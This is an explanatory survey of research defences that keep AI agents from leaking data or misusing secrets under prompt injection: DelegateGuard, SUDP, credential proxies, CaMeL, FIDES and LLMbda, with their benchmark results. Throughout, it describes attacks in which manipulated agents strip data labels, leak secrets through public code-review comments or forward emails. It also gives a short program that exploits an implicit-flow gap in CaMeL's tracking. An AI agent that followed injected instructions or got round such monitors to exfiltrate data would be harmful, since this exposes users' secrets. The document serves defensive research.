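DelegateGuard's conditions cover who is acting, for what purpose, with which kinds of data and where the data is going. They don't cover what the message contains or how much of it there is. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any monitor with this limitation will permit some leaks. Their Proposition 1 applies to sinks that are both authorised and visible to outsiders, such as comments on a public code repository. The proof takes five steps:

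1. Suppose a monitor bases its decision only on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants.
2. Because the sink is authorised, there is some harmless message that the monitor allows an agent to send there.
3. Replace the harmless message with one that contains a secret, and keep everything listed in step 1 the same.
4. The monitor has the same information as before, so it makes the same decision and allows the message.
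5. Outsiders can see the sink, so they can read the secret.

Volume makes no difference, so the agent can disclose an entire document as easily as a sentence.

Step 3 requires the two messages to have the same labels. If labels are reliable, this limits the leak to secrets whose labels the grant already covers. The gap is still serious because a helper often needs sensitive data to do its job. For example, a helper reviewing code for a security flaw has to know about the flaw before the public does.

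However, the labels may not be reliable. The design depends on connectors to attach them, but Tran-Truong and colleagues tested attacks in which a compromised agent declares that its message has no labels. The monitor accepts the declaration, so the agent can send any secret it has through the visible sink.

This is also why a helper allowed to email Alice the summary could send her the full contract instead. Preventing that requires a check on the content, such as the release checks in Agent libOS and MNC.

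### Results on attacked workflows

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising a contract, reviewing code and following up with customers. In the most realistic test, agents based on the model Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages over several turns and could revise a plan once after the monitor refused an action. This test included 45 attacked workflows and 45 clean ones.

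DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 without protection to 9, and the agents still completed all 45 clean tasks. In one attack, the monitor blocked an agent from sending data to a forbidden address, then blocked it again when it retried the same transfer.

All nine leaks went through a public code-review comment. Each of the five workflows had nine attacked versions, so every attacked code review leaked and nothing else did. The 20% leak rate therefore depends on the choice of workflows. If two of the five had used public sinks, the rate might well have been 40%.

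To compare defences, Tran-Truong and colleagues replaced the model with scripted agents:

| Defence | Attacked workflows that leaked | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed sinks | 20% | 100% |
| Label check at each sink | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

The output monitor blocks any message containing a marker planted in the secret data. This stops every leak, but it also stops the contract summary from reaching the user, because the summary is supposed to contain confidential information. A usable content check would have to account for who may receive the secret.

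A fixed list of approved sinks leaked data no more often than DelegateGuard. But in ten other tests, DelegateGuard blocked actions that the fixed list allowed. In five of these, a helper tried to send data after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, a helper tried to send the wrong kind of data to an approved sink. DelegateGuard also prevents a helper from gaining more authority than its parent. Neither a fixed list nor a simple label check records whether this has happened.

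Some of the other results were almost guaranteed. In one test, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 scripted violations, but each involved an unauthorised sink, a child grant wider than its parent or a revoked grant, all of which its rules forbid. It also made no errors on 517,401 Enron emails, but it never reads the text of an email, so this mainly confirms that the software works at that scale. Each check takes one or two microseconds.

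A harder test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the authority the agents already had. Some disguised an action's purpose, removed labels, or passed secrets to another helper through shared memory. Only three leaked data, again through code-review comments. Shared memory gave the attacker no new way to leak data, because the second helper had no external sink either. When Tran-Truong and colleagues repeated the attacks on three more workflows with visible sinks, 36 of 84 succeeded. None succeeded when they treated those sinks as internal.

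The main models tested were small and are now old. When they received injected instructions, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. Current frontier models would probably do so less often, so unprotected systems would have fewer leaks. But the monitor's decisions don't depend on the model, so using a stronger model shouldn't weaken the monitor's protection. A smaller test with models of up to 72 billion parameters had leak rates of 11% to 20%, again only through code review.

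The workflows are a more important limitation. Apart from the Enron emails, they came from templates, and each had only one legitimate sink. A real assistant might need to contact several people in one task, and the adapter would have to work out which ones to include.

### The cost of one extra sink

DelegateGuard enforces whatever grant the adapter issues, even if the grant is wrong. To measure the effect of such mistakes, Tran-Truong and colleagues ran the same 45 attacks with 11 versions of the adapter's output. The narrowest grant allowed none of the attacks, but adding one unnecessary external sink, a web address included for convenience, allowed 30.

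Those 30 were all the attempts to send data outside and all the attempts to give a child agent more authority. The new sink was part of the parent's grant, so passing it to a child agent no longer counted as widening authority. Only the 15 attacks that used a cancelled grant still failed.

Most other mistakes either had no effect or made the agents less useful. Leaving out permission to transmit blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. Extra labels, an extra operation and extra delegation depth let no attacks through, although extra labels could matter more in a workflow with a public sink. Missing labels were also harmless by themselves, because the attacker's address was still outside the grant.

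Tran-Truong and colleagues would therefore require the user's confirmation or an organisational rule before the adapter adds any new external sink. They would also, by default, stop unlabelled data from leaving.

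## SUDP: using a secret without giving it to the agent

Anyone who reads a leaked password can act as the user until somebody changes it, whereas a leaked contract reveals only its own terms. The same risk applies to signing keys and to API keys, which are passwords that software uses to call web services. DelegateGuard's revocation wouldn't help, because a thief can present a stolen key directly to the service without going through the monitor. A single leak can therefore give a thief access for months after the task ends.

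Agents also leave copies of secrets in several places. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists where copies of an API key can end up after a user pastes it into a chat, including the conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, code it generates and error messages.

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines reusable authority as the ability to use a secret, or something derived from it, to cause more than one operation at a service. Most agent software gives the agent that authority just to get one operation done. The paper's Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), introduced in April 2026, lets the agent cause an approved operation without holding the secret.

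### Approving one payment

SUDP has three roles. The requester is the agent, including any tool software or memory that the model's output can influence. The authoriser is usually the user, who approves operations with a passkey, a signing key that never leaves the user's device and works only after a fingerprint or PIN check. The custodian is a program outside the agent that stores the encrypted secrets and uses them. It can run on the user's computer, on a server or in special hardware. The service where the secret is used, such as a bank, doesn't have to change anything.

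Take the earlier example of a user who wants to send €60 to a friend. The agent's request becomes a structured operation, o = (act, bind, valid), with fields like these:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| act.type | use |
| act.target | bank.api_key |
| act.scope | create a transfer; payee: the friend's account number; amount: 6000 cents; currency: EUR |
| bind.redeemer | the custodian's identifier |
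| valid.exp | 14:05 |
| valid.multiplicity | one |

The target field names the secret without containing it. The amount is in whole cents because SUDP's reference code rejects floating-point numbers, which two computers may write differently. The payment then goes through six steps:

1. The agent makes its usual call to the bank, with a reference in place of the key. Software outside the agent converts the call into o.
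2. The custodian generates a random freshness token r, which expires within minutes, and sends o and r to the user's device.
3. The device displays the operation. If the user approves, the passkey signs β = H(d ‖ r ‖ H(o)). H is a hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and d is a fixed label that keeps the signature from being valid for any other purpose.
4. The same use of the passkey produces an unlocking key, W. The device sends o, r, the signature and W to the custodian over an encrypted channel. Together these form the grant, which here covers one operation instead of a whole task.
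5. The custodian crosses r off its list, checks the expiry time and the redeemer, recomputes β from the operation it received, and verifies the signature.
6. The custodian uses W to unlock its store, takes out the bank key, makes the transfer and returns the result to the agent.

The agent may see the operation, the token, the signature and the result, but none of these lets it make a second payment. It can also carry the grant to the custodian, because the user's device can encrypt the grant so that only the custodian can decrypt it. The device receives the operation but doesn't need the bank key. The bank receives an ordinary authenticated request.

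W ties the approval to the secret. The custodian encrypts its store with a key K and keeps K only in encrypted form, which W is needed to decrypt. Between operations the custodian cannot read its own store, so an attacker who copies its disk gets nothing usable without the user's passkey.

### Changing the amount after approval

Suppose hidden text in the user's bank transactions causes the agent to change the amount to 600,000 cents after the user has approved 6,000. The altered operation has a different hash, so the custodian computes a different β, the signature doesn't match, and the bank key stays locked. The custodian has already marked r as used, so the agent can't submit the original grant either and needs a new approval. If the agent changes the amount before approval, the user's screen shows the altered amount, €6,000. AgentCap's banking policy would have let this change through.

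Crossing off r also prevents replay. If the agent submits the grant again, the custodian no longer recognises the token. But if the bank's reply is lost, the agent has to ask for a new grant because the first has already been used, and the user could unknowingly approve a duplicate payment. An idempotency key in the scope field would guard against that.

The signature covers only what is in o. Imagine that the bank accepts an optional field that repeats a transfer every month, and that the software in step 1 leaves it out of o. The user would approve one payment while the agent set up twelve a year. Yu and colleagues rule this out by assumption, with three preconditions:

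- The operation includes every field that affects the authority being used.
- The user's device displays the operation completely and accurately.
- The custodian's call depends only on the approved operation, the secret and any content whose hash the operation contains.

Someone has to make sure these conditions hold for each service. According to the documentation for version 0.2.1 of SUDP's code, whoever deploys it is responsible for both converting tool calls and providing the trusted display.

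One signature can cover a list of operations, so the user doesn't have to approve every call separately. A standing grant can allow unlimited uses until it expires, which Yu and colleagues suggest for low-risk jobs such as reading an inbox. But the custodian presumably has to keep the unlocking key available until the standing grant expires, because its record of an accepted grant includes W. Version 0.1 of the code avoided this problem by rejecting standing grants.

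### What the proof covers

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties. Four of them concern an attacker who controls the agent and the network:

- Every operation traces back to an authorisation by the user.
- The custodian performs the operation the user authorised and no other.
- The number and timing of uses stay within the limits the user signed.
- Taking over the agent doesn't reveal the secret.

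The other three properties concern stronger attackers, who can copy the custodian's disk, read its memory while it is working, or steal a secret from one period and try to use it in another. Yu and colleagues prove the first four properties and the one about disks under standard cryptographic assumptions. Protection across periods also requires the service to replace and cancel old secrets. SUDP alone can't protect the custodian's memory, so Yu and colleagues would run the custodian in hardware that shields memory from the rest of the machine.

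For the authorisation properties, the proof bounds the attacker's chance of success:

Pr[success] ≤ N·ε₁ + ε₂ + q²/2^λ

N is the number of passkeys, ε₁ the chance of forging a signature, ε₂ the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, q the number of requests, and λ the length of r in bits. Suppose the custodian accepts an operation and token that the user never signed together. If the passkey never signed the resulting β, the attacker has forged a signature. If it did sign β, it did so for a different operation or token, so the attacker has found two inputs with the same hash. The last term covers the chance that the custodian generates the same token twice. With 128-bit tokens and a million requests, that chance is below 1 in 10²⁶.

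The limits on expiry and number of uses don't appear in the bound because the model assumes that the custodian enforces them correctly, which makes an attacker's chance of exceeding them zero by definition. The whole argument also depends on the custodian running honest code. Yu and colleagues wrote the proofs by hand and left checking them with automated tools to future work.

Their implementation has about 4,500 lines of Rust for the custodian and 1,600 of TypeScript for the other two roles. A call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds on average, versus 0.45 for a direct call with an API key. Both tests ran on a single machine with a simulated passkey, so the times exclude the seconds a person needs to read and approve a request. Yu and colleagues didn't test SUDP with a working agent, so there is no attack success rate or utility to compare with AgentCap's. They list the overhead of approvals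 in realistic use as an open question.

### Vaults and credential proxies

Many developers keep secrets in a vault, a service that stores them in one place and controls who can retrieve them. According to Bitwarden's *Secrets Manager Rust SDK*, a program that presents an access token can retrieve one secret or every secret in a project. A vault keeps secrets out of source code and makes them easier to replace. But once an agent retrieves a secret, it has that secret from then on. Hidden text in a document could make the agent send the secret to an attacker, or use its access token to fetch the project's other secrets.

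A credential proxy keeps the secret away from the agent by adding it to requests on their way out. Docker sells one for coding agents, which it runs in isolated virtual machines called sandboxes. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the agent sees only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed". When the agent sends a request, a proxy on the user's computer checks the destination, looks up the matching credential and writes it into the request's authentication header.

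The proxy matches requests by domain and doesn't check whether the user wanted a particular operation. The built-in GitHub setting adds the user's token to requests for six domains, including gist.github.com, where people share snippets of text. An agent following an attacker's instructions could therefore publish a confidential file on GitHub without learning the token, if the token's permissions and the network rules allow it. Keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines, can be misused in the same way. In the setup described in Docker's *Isolation layers*, the private key stays on the user's computer, but any process in the sandbox can request a login or a signature made with it.

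With some settings, even the secret may reach the agent. One option sends real OAuth tokens into the sandbox. Another, which Docker labels experimental, replaces a placeholder with the real secret wherever it appears in a request to an approved domain. If that domain stores text, an agent might be able to post a comment containing the placeholder and read back the secret, unless the proxy also filters responses.

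Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends the proxy pattern too, but warns that an agent can still send data to any domain the proxy allows. It also notes that because most web traffic is encrypted, a general-purpose proxy has to decrypt each request before it can add a credential, and the agent's machine must be set up to trust the proxy's certificate. The alternative is to write a tool for each service and have it make the authenticated call outside the sandbox.

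Kenney and colleagues tested a proxy made by their own company, Corvic AI, and all 16 checks came out as they had predicted. Code in the sandbox could call GitHub as a logged-in user, but it couldn't find the token in its settings, outgoing headers or the usual files. Three websites that echo back whatever they receive also returned no token. The tests didn't cover redirects or a compromised destination. In the company's own risk scores, which are judgments rather than measurements, the proxy cut the score for pasted secrets from 25 to 4, but the score for credentials with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

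| Failure | Vault that hands over the secret | Credential proxy | SUDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manipulated agent copies the secret | Not prevented | Prevented if the real value never enters the sandbox | Prevented |
| A manipulated agent misuses the account | Not prevented | Limited to the domains or requests the proxy allows | Needs the user's approval |
| The agent repeats an approved operation | Not prevented | Not prevented unless the proxy tracks it | Prevented by a single-use grant |
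| A thief copies the stored secrets from disk | Depends on where the unlocking key is | Depends on where the unlocking key is | Prevented |
| An attacker takes over the vault, proxy or custodian while it is running | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Developers can make a proxy stricter. *Caging the Agents* describes one for healthcare that limits the rate, destination and size of requests, though none of those limits would catch a payment to the wrong payee. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a stricter design with keys held in hardware, permissions signed by a person and approval of individual actions. For reading public code repositories, an ordinary proxy with a read-only token is probably enough. SUDP's extra step makes more sense for payments, deletions and signatures.

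### Bad approvals, sensitive results and a valuable target

SUDP carries out whatever the user signs. If a forged bill contains an attacker's account number, the agent may request the payment without detecting the forgery, and the user may approve it because the amount and the supplier's name look right. Users who get frequent requests are less likely to read them carefully, which is also a problem with GAAP.

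Approving each operation separately can also hide what several of them do together. A user might let an agent copy the contract into a project folder, then later let it give a partner company access to that folder. Each request looks reasonable, but together they disclose the contract. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a "Cumulative Consent Ledger", which shows the reviewer the combined effect of the pending action and earlier ones. The paper's monitor sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects that agents caused.

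The result of an operation can be as sensitive as the secret used to perform it. SUDP guarantees that the custodian won't return anything from its own store, but the service's response may contain new secrets. If the user approves a call that creates an API key, the response will normally include the key, which gives the agent the reusable authority that SUDP was meant to withhold. Similarly, a call that reads an inbox may return a password-reset link. The agent could also use a signature elsewhere, so Yu and colleagues require the operation to specify the exact message and the signature's intended recipient. For ordinary data, such as a bank statement that should go only to an accountant, Agent libOS and MNC check the content and recipient of each release.

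The custodian is also a more attractive target than any single agent. To use one secret, it decrypts the entire store, so malware running inside it during a €60 payment could read every other key the user has saved. Hosted services concentrate the risk further. In 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets users had stored for their hosted applications, and advised those affected to replace them. Kenney and colleagues, who cite the incident, note that it doesn't show that the intruders took or used every secret.

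Yu and colleagues advise against a backup master key because it would make the custodian an even better target for attackers. They suggest that users register a spare passkey, since without a master key, a user who loses every passkey also loses access to the stored secrets. Users could also limit the damage from a break-in by keeping the bank key in a separate store with its own custodian. Approving a routine call to another service would then never unlock the bank key.

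## FIDES and CaMeL: tracking data and releasing limited answers

SUDP can keep a password away from an agent because the agent doesn't need to read it, but a model has to read a contract to summarize it. If the same model also chooses the tool calls, hidden text in the contract can affect every later call. CaMeL and FIDES use separate models for reading the data and choosing the tool calls, record where each piece of data came from, and check that record before allowing a tool call.

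### A planner that never reads the contract

The programmer Simon Willison proposed this separation in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. As Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe it in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, a privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can only return a value.

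Ordinary software passes data between the privileged and quarantined models under variable names. In the contract example, the privileged model receives only the variable name #contract, not the text. It calls the quarantined model to summarise #contract, and the software stores the result as #summary. The privileged model then calls the mail tool to send #summary to Alice, and the software inserts the text as the message goes out. The hidden instruction still reaches the quarantined model, which may well follow it, but that model can't send email, so the worst it can do is write a bad summary.

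The pattern protects the choice of tool calls but not every value in them. Suppose the user wants the summary sent to the address for notices given in the contract. The quarantined model has to extract that address, and the hidden text could make it return the attacker's address instead. CaMeL and FIDES therefore add labels that travel with each value.

### CaMeL's program and interpreter

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its privileged model writes a program from the user's request before any model reads untrusted data. For the contract, the program might be:

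```
contract = read_file("contract.pdf")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", contract)
send_email(to="alice@partner.example", body=summary)
```

Nothing in the contract can add a fourth line to the program. An interpreter runs the program and records which sources each value depends on and who may read it. By the third line, it has recorded that the address came from the user and that the summary depends on the contract. Before it sends the email, it checks those records against a policy for the mail tool. If the policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader, the interpreter blocks the email because Alice isn't listed as a permitted reader of the contract.

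Debenedetti and colleagues call these records "capabilities", but they are labels on data. Unlike the tokens in AgentCap or DelegateGuard, they don't give their holder permission to do anything.

CaMeL's program can contain conditions, such as sending an email only if the contract has a penalty clause. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that its plan can't depend on results that arrive along the way. If a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, the privileged model can't write the program, because the steps are in the email, which it isn't allowed to read.

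### Hidden variables in FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planner choose one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does. Each message, tool result and argument has a label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and lists its permitted readers. Combined data gets the join of its inputs' labels, so it is untrusted if any input was.

The planner's conversation also has a label, which covers everything in it. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the conversation's label. If showing a field to the planner would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows only the variable's name. It shows the other fields as usual. For example, the planner might see an email's timestamp and authenticated sender but not its subject or body.

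The planner has two ways to use a hidden variable:

- It can pass the variable to an isolated model with a question. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, whose label combines those of the conversation and the variables used.
- It can inspect the variable, which puts the text into the conversation. The conversation then takes on the text's label, so the agent may lose access to some tools for the rest of the task.

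FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its planner has the option to inspect data. The planner can read the to-do list, though it may then need someone's approval to carry out the items.

### Two policies for tool calls

FIDES checks two policies before a call. Kolluri and colleagues name them as follows:

- **Trusted action.** The planner must have chosen the tool in a trusted conversation, and every argument that the policy protects must also be trusted.
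- **Permitted flow.** Every recipient must be a permitted reader of the data. If R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers, the check is R ⊆ S.

Permitted flow alone doesn't stop prompt injection, because an injected instruction could still make the agent send a message, though only to people already allowed to read it. Trusted action stops the injected instruction from choosing the tool call, but it doesn't check whether the recipient may see the data.

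In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Kolluri and colleagues require trusted action for calls with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer. For calls that send data out, they accept either policy. They note that requiring both would give stronger protection but block more legitimate messages.

### Summarising three emails

Suppose Emma asks an agent to summarise her three latest emails and send her the result on Slack. The emails are from Bob, Carol and a stranger called Dan. FIDES takes the permitted readers of each email to be its sender and recipients. Dan's email tells the agent to forward Emma's other messages to him. The agent makes three calls:

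1. read_emails(number=3). FIDES stores the text as #read_emails_0, so the conversation stays trusted.
2. query_llm(prompt="Summarise these emails", input=#read_emails_0). The isolated model writes a summary, which FIDES stores as #query_llm_0. The summary is untrusted, and its permitted readers are {Emma, Bob} ∩ {Emma, Carol} ∩ {Emma, Dan} = {Emma}.
3. send_message(to=Emma, message=#query_llm_0). Only Emma's request influenced the choice of tool and recipient, so the call satisfies trusted action. Emma may read the summary, so it satisfies permitted flow too.

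Suppose Emma wants the summary to go to her manager, Priya. Priya isn't a permitted reader, so the call fails the permitted flow policy. It still satisfies trusted action, because Emma named Priya and the planner has read nothing from Dan. Under the rule that a call must satisfy only one of the two policies, the message goes out, and Emma's instruction serves as a controlled release. An agent that had read the emails directly would fail both checks.

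### Who decides on the release

The Priya example illustrates robust declassification, which requires that an attacker can't influence the decision to release restricted data. In FIDES, data can reach a new reader only if the planner chose the call in a trusted conversation. Dan's email can't add a recipient or make the agent send a message.

It can still affect what the message contains. The summary is an untrusted argument, which the policy has to allow so that the agent can summarise strangers' emails. The FIDES paper acknowledges that an email could tell the isolated model to produce an empty summary. A more harmful instruction might get the model to copy a password from Bob's email into the summary for Priya. The attacker would then help choose what is released, as in Sabelfeld and Sands's credit card example. Neither FIDES nor DelegateGuard checks whether the text is suitable for its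 recipient.

Summarising each email in a separate query would help, because Dan's text would never be in the same conversation as Bob's. But Dan could still put a phishing link in the summary of his own email.

### Answers from a short list

Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the hidden text. Suppose Emma asks the agent to check the three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to her calendar. The planner can't decide whether to make the calendar call until it knows whether there is a request. If it inspects the emails, Dan's instruction enters the conversation.

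FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering "yes" or "no", and the software that generates the answer enforces this. The planner inspects the answer and, if it is "yes", has the isolated model extract the date and participants into another variable. The planner then passes that variable to the calendar without reading it.

To support this, FIDES adds a type to each label and orders the types by how much information they can carry. Yes/no answers carry the least, followed by choices from a fixed list and then free text. A policy can let an untrusted yes/no answer influence a consequential call, which is a form of endorsement, while refusing untrusted free text. Dan could cause a false meeting to appear and choose its date and guests, but he couldn't get the planner to forward an email.

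The amount of information is easy to calculate. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits:

| Answer | Options | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three actions | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| A six-digit code | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| 100 characters of lowercase letters and spaces | 27¹⁰⁰ | 475 bits |

If the planner makes k queries with n possible answers each, the answers can reveal up to k log₂ n bits in total. Twenty yes/no answers can therefore identify any six-digit code, since they have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations and there are only 1,000,000 codes. The first query might check whether the code is at least 500,000, and each later one halves the remaining range. Anyone who can observe what the agent does with each answer can work out the code too.

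FIDES's type labels don't show how many questions have been answered. Combining two labels gives the less restrictive of their types, so twenty "yes/no" answers combined are still labeled "yes/no". A policy that treats these answers as harmless would need a separate limit on how many the agent may use.

Repetition matters less for prompt injection than for leaks. Twenty bits could encode a very short instruction, but the planner would have to request it letter by letter, and nothing in the emails can make it do so.

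### When one bit is enough

The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how much the answer matters. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release. The reply is only "yes" or "no", but it determines whether a confidential document leaves the organisation. If Dan can influence the text the answer comes from, he can get the whole document released by changing that one bit.

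Zhou and Zhang would therefore check whether a source has the authority to make the decision, however short its answer is. A stranger's email can be evidence that somebody proposed a meeting, but it can't approve a release because Emma's grant doesn't give the stranger that role. In FIDES, this would mean allowing yes/no answers for the calendar but not for messages that carry confidential data to a new reader.

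The limited-answer mechanism also lacks test results. The FIDES paper left it out of its experiments because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

### What FIDES proves about secrecy

Noninterference forbids public output from depending on secrets, so it rules out leaking even a single bit. FIDES proves a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which protects the data that tool calls carry but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes.

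Take two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets, so that an attacker can't tell them apart. Write this as d₁ =ₗ d₂. Suppose an agent starting from d₁ makes a particular sequence of tool calls, and let g be the effect of that sequence on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that for every such d₂:

g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

In other words, if the same calls ran on the other version of the data, the attacker would still see no difference.

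Suppose the agent emails Alice "please call me" only if the contract contains a penalty clause, and let d₁ and d₂ be the contract with and without that clause. Running the call made for d₁ on d₂ would send the same words, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy. It violates noninterference because an agent that started from d₂ would send nothing. If the email quoted the contract, the same call would produce different messages for d₁ and d₂, and the agent would violate explicit secrecy too.

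The FIDES paper argues that noninterference would be too restrictive, because the agent could make almost no calls with publicly visible effects after any call that might have read a secret. Explicit secrecy is a reasonable compromise when the main worry is an agent sending whole documents to strangers, but it is less suitable when the secret is a single fact, such as whether a company plans to sue. The proof also leaves out timing and treats the model as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output.

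### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL tracks some of the leaks that explicit secrecy ignores. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that emails an attacker if a customer's balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL blocks the email, even if its text is harmless, because the decision to send it depends on the balance. But a slightly longer program gets around the check. It works roughly like this:

```
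rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("attacker", "rich!")
```

If the balance is high, tmp becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the fourth line, so rich stays true and keeps its public label. CaMeL treats the decision to send the email as based on public data and allows it. If the balance is low, the fourth line makes rich false and the program sends nothing. Either way, the attacker learns whether the balance is high. The leak arises because the interpreter can't label an assignment that it never runs. Denning described this kind of leak in the 1970s.

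A second leak is in the code around the interpreter. When the policy blocks a run, an ordinary Python loop that CaMeL doesn't track can try again. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. By adapting each attempt to the last result, the program could recover an entire secret, such as a six-digit code in about twenty attempts.

These examples show that CaMeL's tracking has gaps, but they aren't attacks on a working agent. CaMeL's privileged model writes the program from the user's request, so an attacker can't simply insert these lines through an email. The gaps matter more if the user pastes in text from someone else, or if the model writes such a program by mistake.

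### LLMbda's machine-checked guarantee

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to close such gaps. It is based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language that computer scientists use to prove properties of programs. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model.

LLMbda gives programmers commands for building the dual-LLM pattern or a different arrangement, so they aren't tied to a fixed pair of models. The "fork" command copies the current conversation, runs a step in the copy, and then discards the copy. An agent could read Dan's email in a fork and return only the summary, so the main conversation would never contain the email. The summary would keep its untrusted label. Another command, "clear", empties the conversation.

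The main theorem establishes a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. Noninterference here means that changing a secret doesn't change the probability of any public result. The theorem uses probabilities because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Like most guarantees of this kind, it doesn't cover what someone can learn from whether a program finishes.

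Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The interpreter that calls the model is part of the same Lean code, so the theorems apply to the software that runs. By contrast, FIDES's guarantee covers one fixed agent loop, and CaMeL has no comparable theorem.

LLMbda allows exceptions through an explicit "endorse" command. Suppose an agent extracts the notice address from the contract, checks it against the company's directory, and endorses it. The address becomes trusted, but stays just as confidential. By a second theorem, relaxing the integrity part of a label leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact, and relaxing the confidentiality part leaves the integrity guarantee intact. The command also makes exceptions easier to find, since a reviewer can search the program for "endorse". Garby and colleagues object that with FIDES's yes/no answers,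 a reviewer can't tell from a given run whether an accepted value was an intended release or a leak.

The theorems don't establish that an endorsement was wise or that the original labels were right. If the directory contains the attacker's address, LLMbda will endorse it like any other.

### Results on AgentDojo

In the June 2025 version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues found a larger drop in the banking setting, where turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility. Their own agent, built in LLMbda with its checks always on, did about as well there as CaMeL with its checks off. Attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. The result is promising but comes from a single setting, in which many tasks involve following instructions in a file.

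The first version of the FIDES paper, from May 2025, gives the clearest evidence of how much each part of the system reduces attacks. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With hidden variables alone, 21 still succeeded, because the planner could inspect a variable and then follow instructions in its text. Adding the policy checks reduced the number to zero.

That zero was close to guaranteed, because the paper's setup marked every field that AgentDojo's attacks use as untrusted. The count also leaves out three attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful. The paper attributes such cases to scoring errors, messages that the policy permits, and attacks that only change the text of a reply. AgentCap's tests included attacks of that last kind, so the two attack success rates aren't directly comparable.

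Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, published newer utility figures in February 2026. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to systems like FIDES. A protected agent had to finish each task without help, while the unprotected agent it was compared with could make any call it liked. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before many consequential calls. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many approvals each agent would need. These are their results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs of the 97 tasks:

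| Agent | Utility with no approvals | Utility with at most one per task | Utility with unlimited approvals | Approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels but no hidden variables | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

On this measure, FIDES does better than an agent without labels, both when working alone and when a person can help. But the results depend heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited approvals, while the agent without labels completed 72.2%. GPT-4o often seems to have struggled with the variables, since the first version of the FIDES paper describes it confusing their names and making unnecessary calls.

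Some tasks remain difficult for any planner that avoids untrusted text. The FIDES paper classifies AgentDojo's tasks by hand. In 20 of the 97, including seven of the 16 banking tasks, the right steps depend on what the agent finds. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES's planner had the amounts and dates but not the hidden descriptions. It classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo scored this as a success and no policy blocked the change, but the planner's choice was a guess based on incomplete information.

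### Planning around the policies

Prudentia, the last agent in the table, is FIDES with a planner that knows the labels and policies. Before it inspects a variable, it has to explain why and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each call. For example, if an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent can then carry out all ten without separate approvals.

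Asking the user for one decision instead of ten should reduce the temptation to click through requests. But it also makes a mistake more harmful, because a user who overlooks an eleventh item an attacker added endorses that too. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their figures that the user approves every legitimate request and stops every attack. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

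They don't offer a similar shortcut for confidentiality. Whether private data may leave depends heavily on the situation, so they prefer to have the user approve each call that would release it.

Prudentia also blocked every attack in WASP, a benchmark in which an agent comments on or upvotes posts on simulated websites, and it needed no approvals. The attacks diverted an ordinary agent from its task in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. These tasks suit the design particularly well, since an agent doesn't have to read a post to upvote it.

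Because of the extra steps, FIDES with GPT-4o cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as an agent with labels but no hidden variables, and Prudentia cost about 4 to 10 times as much. The average task still cost less than seven US cents, and Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to make either system cheaper.

### Where the labels come from

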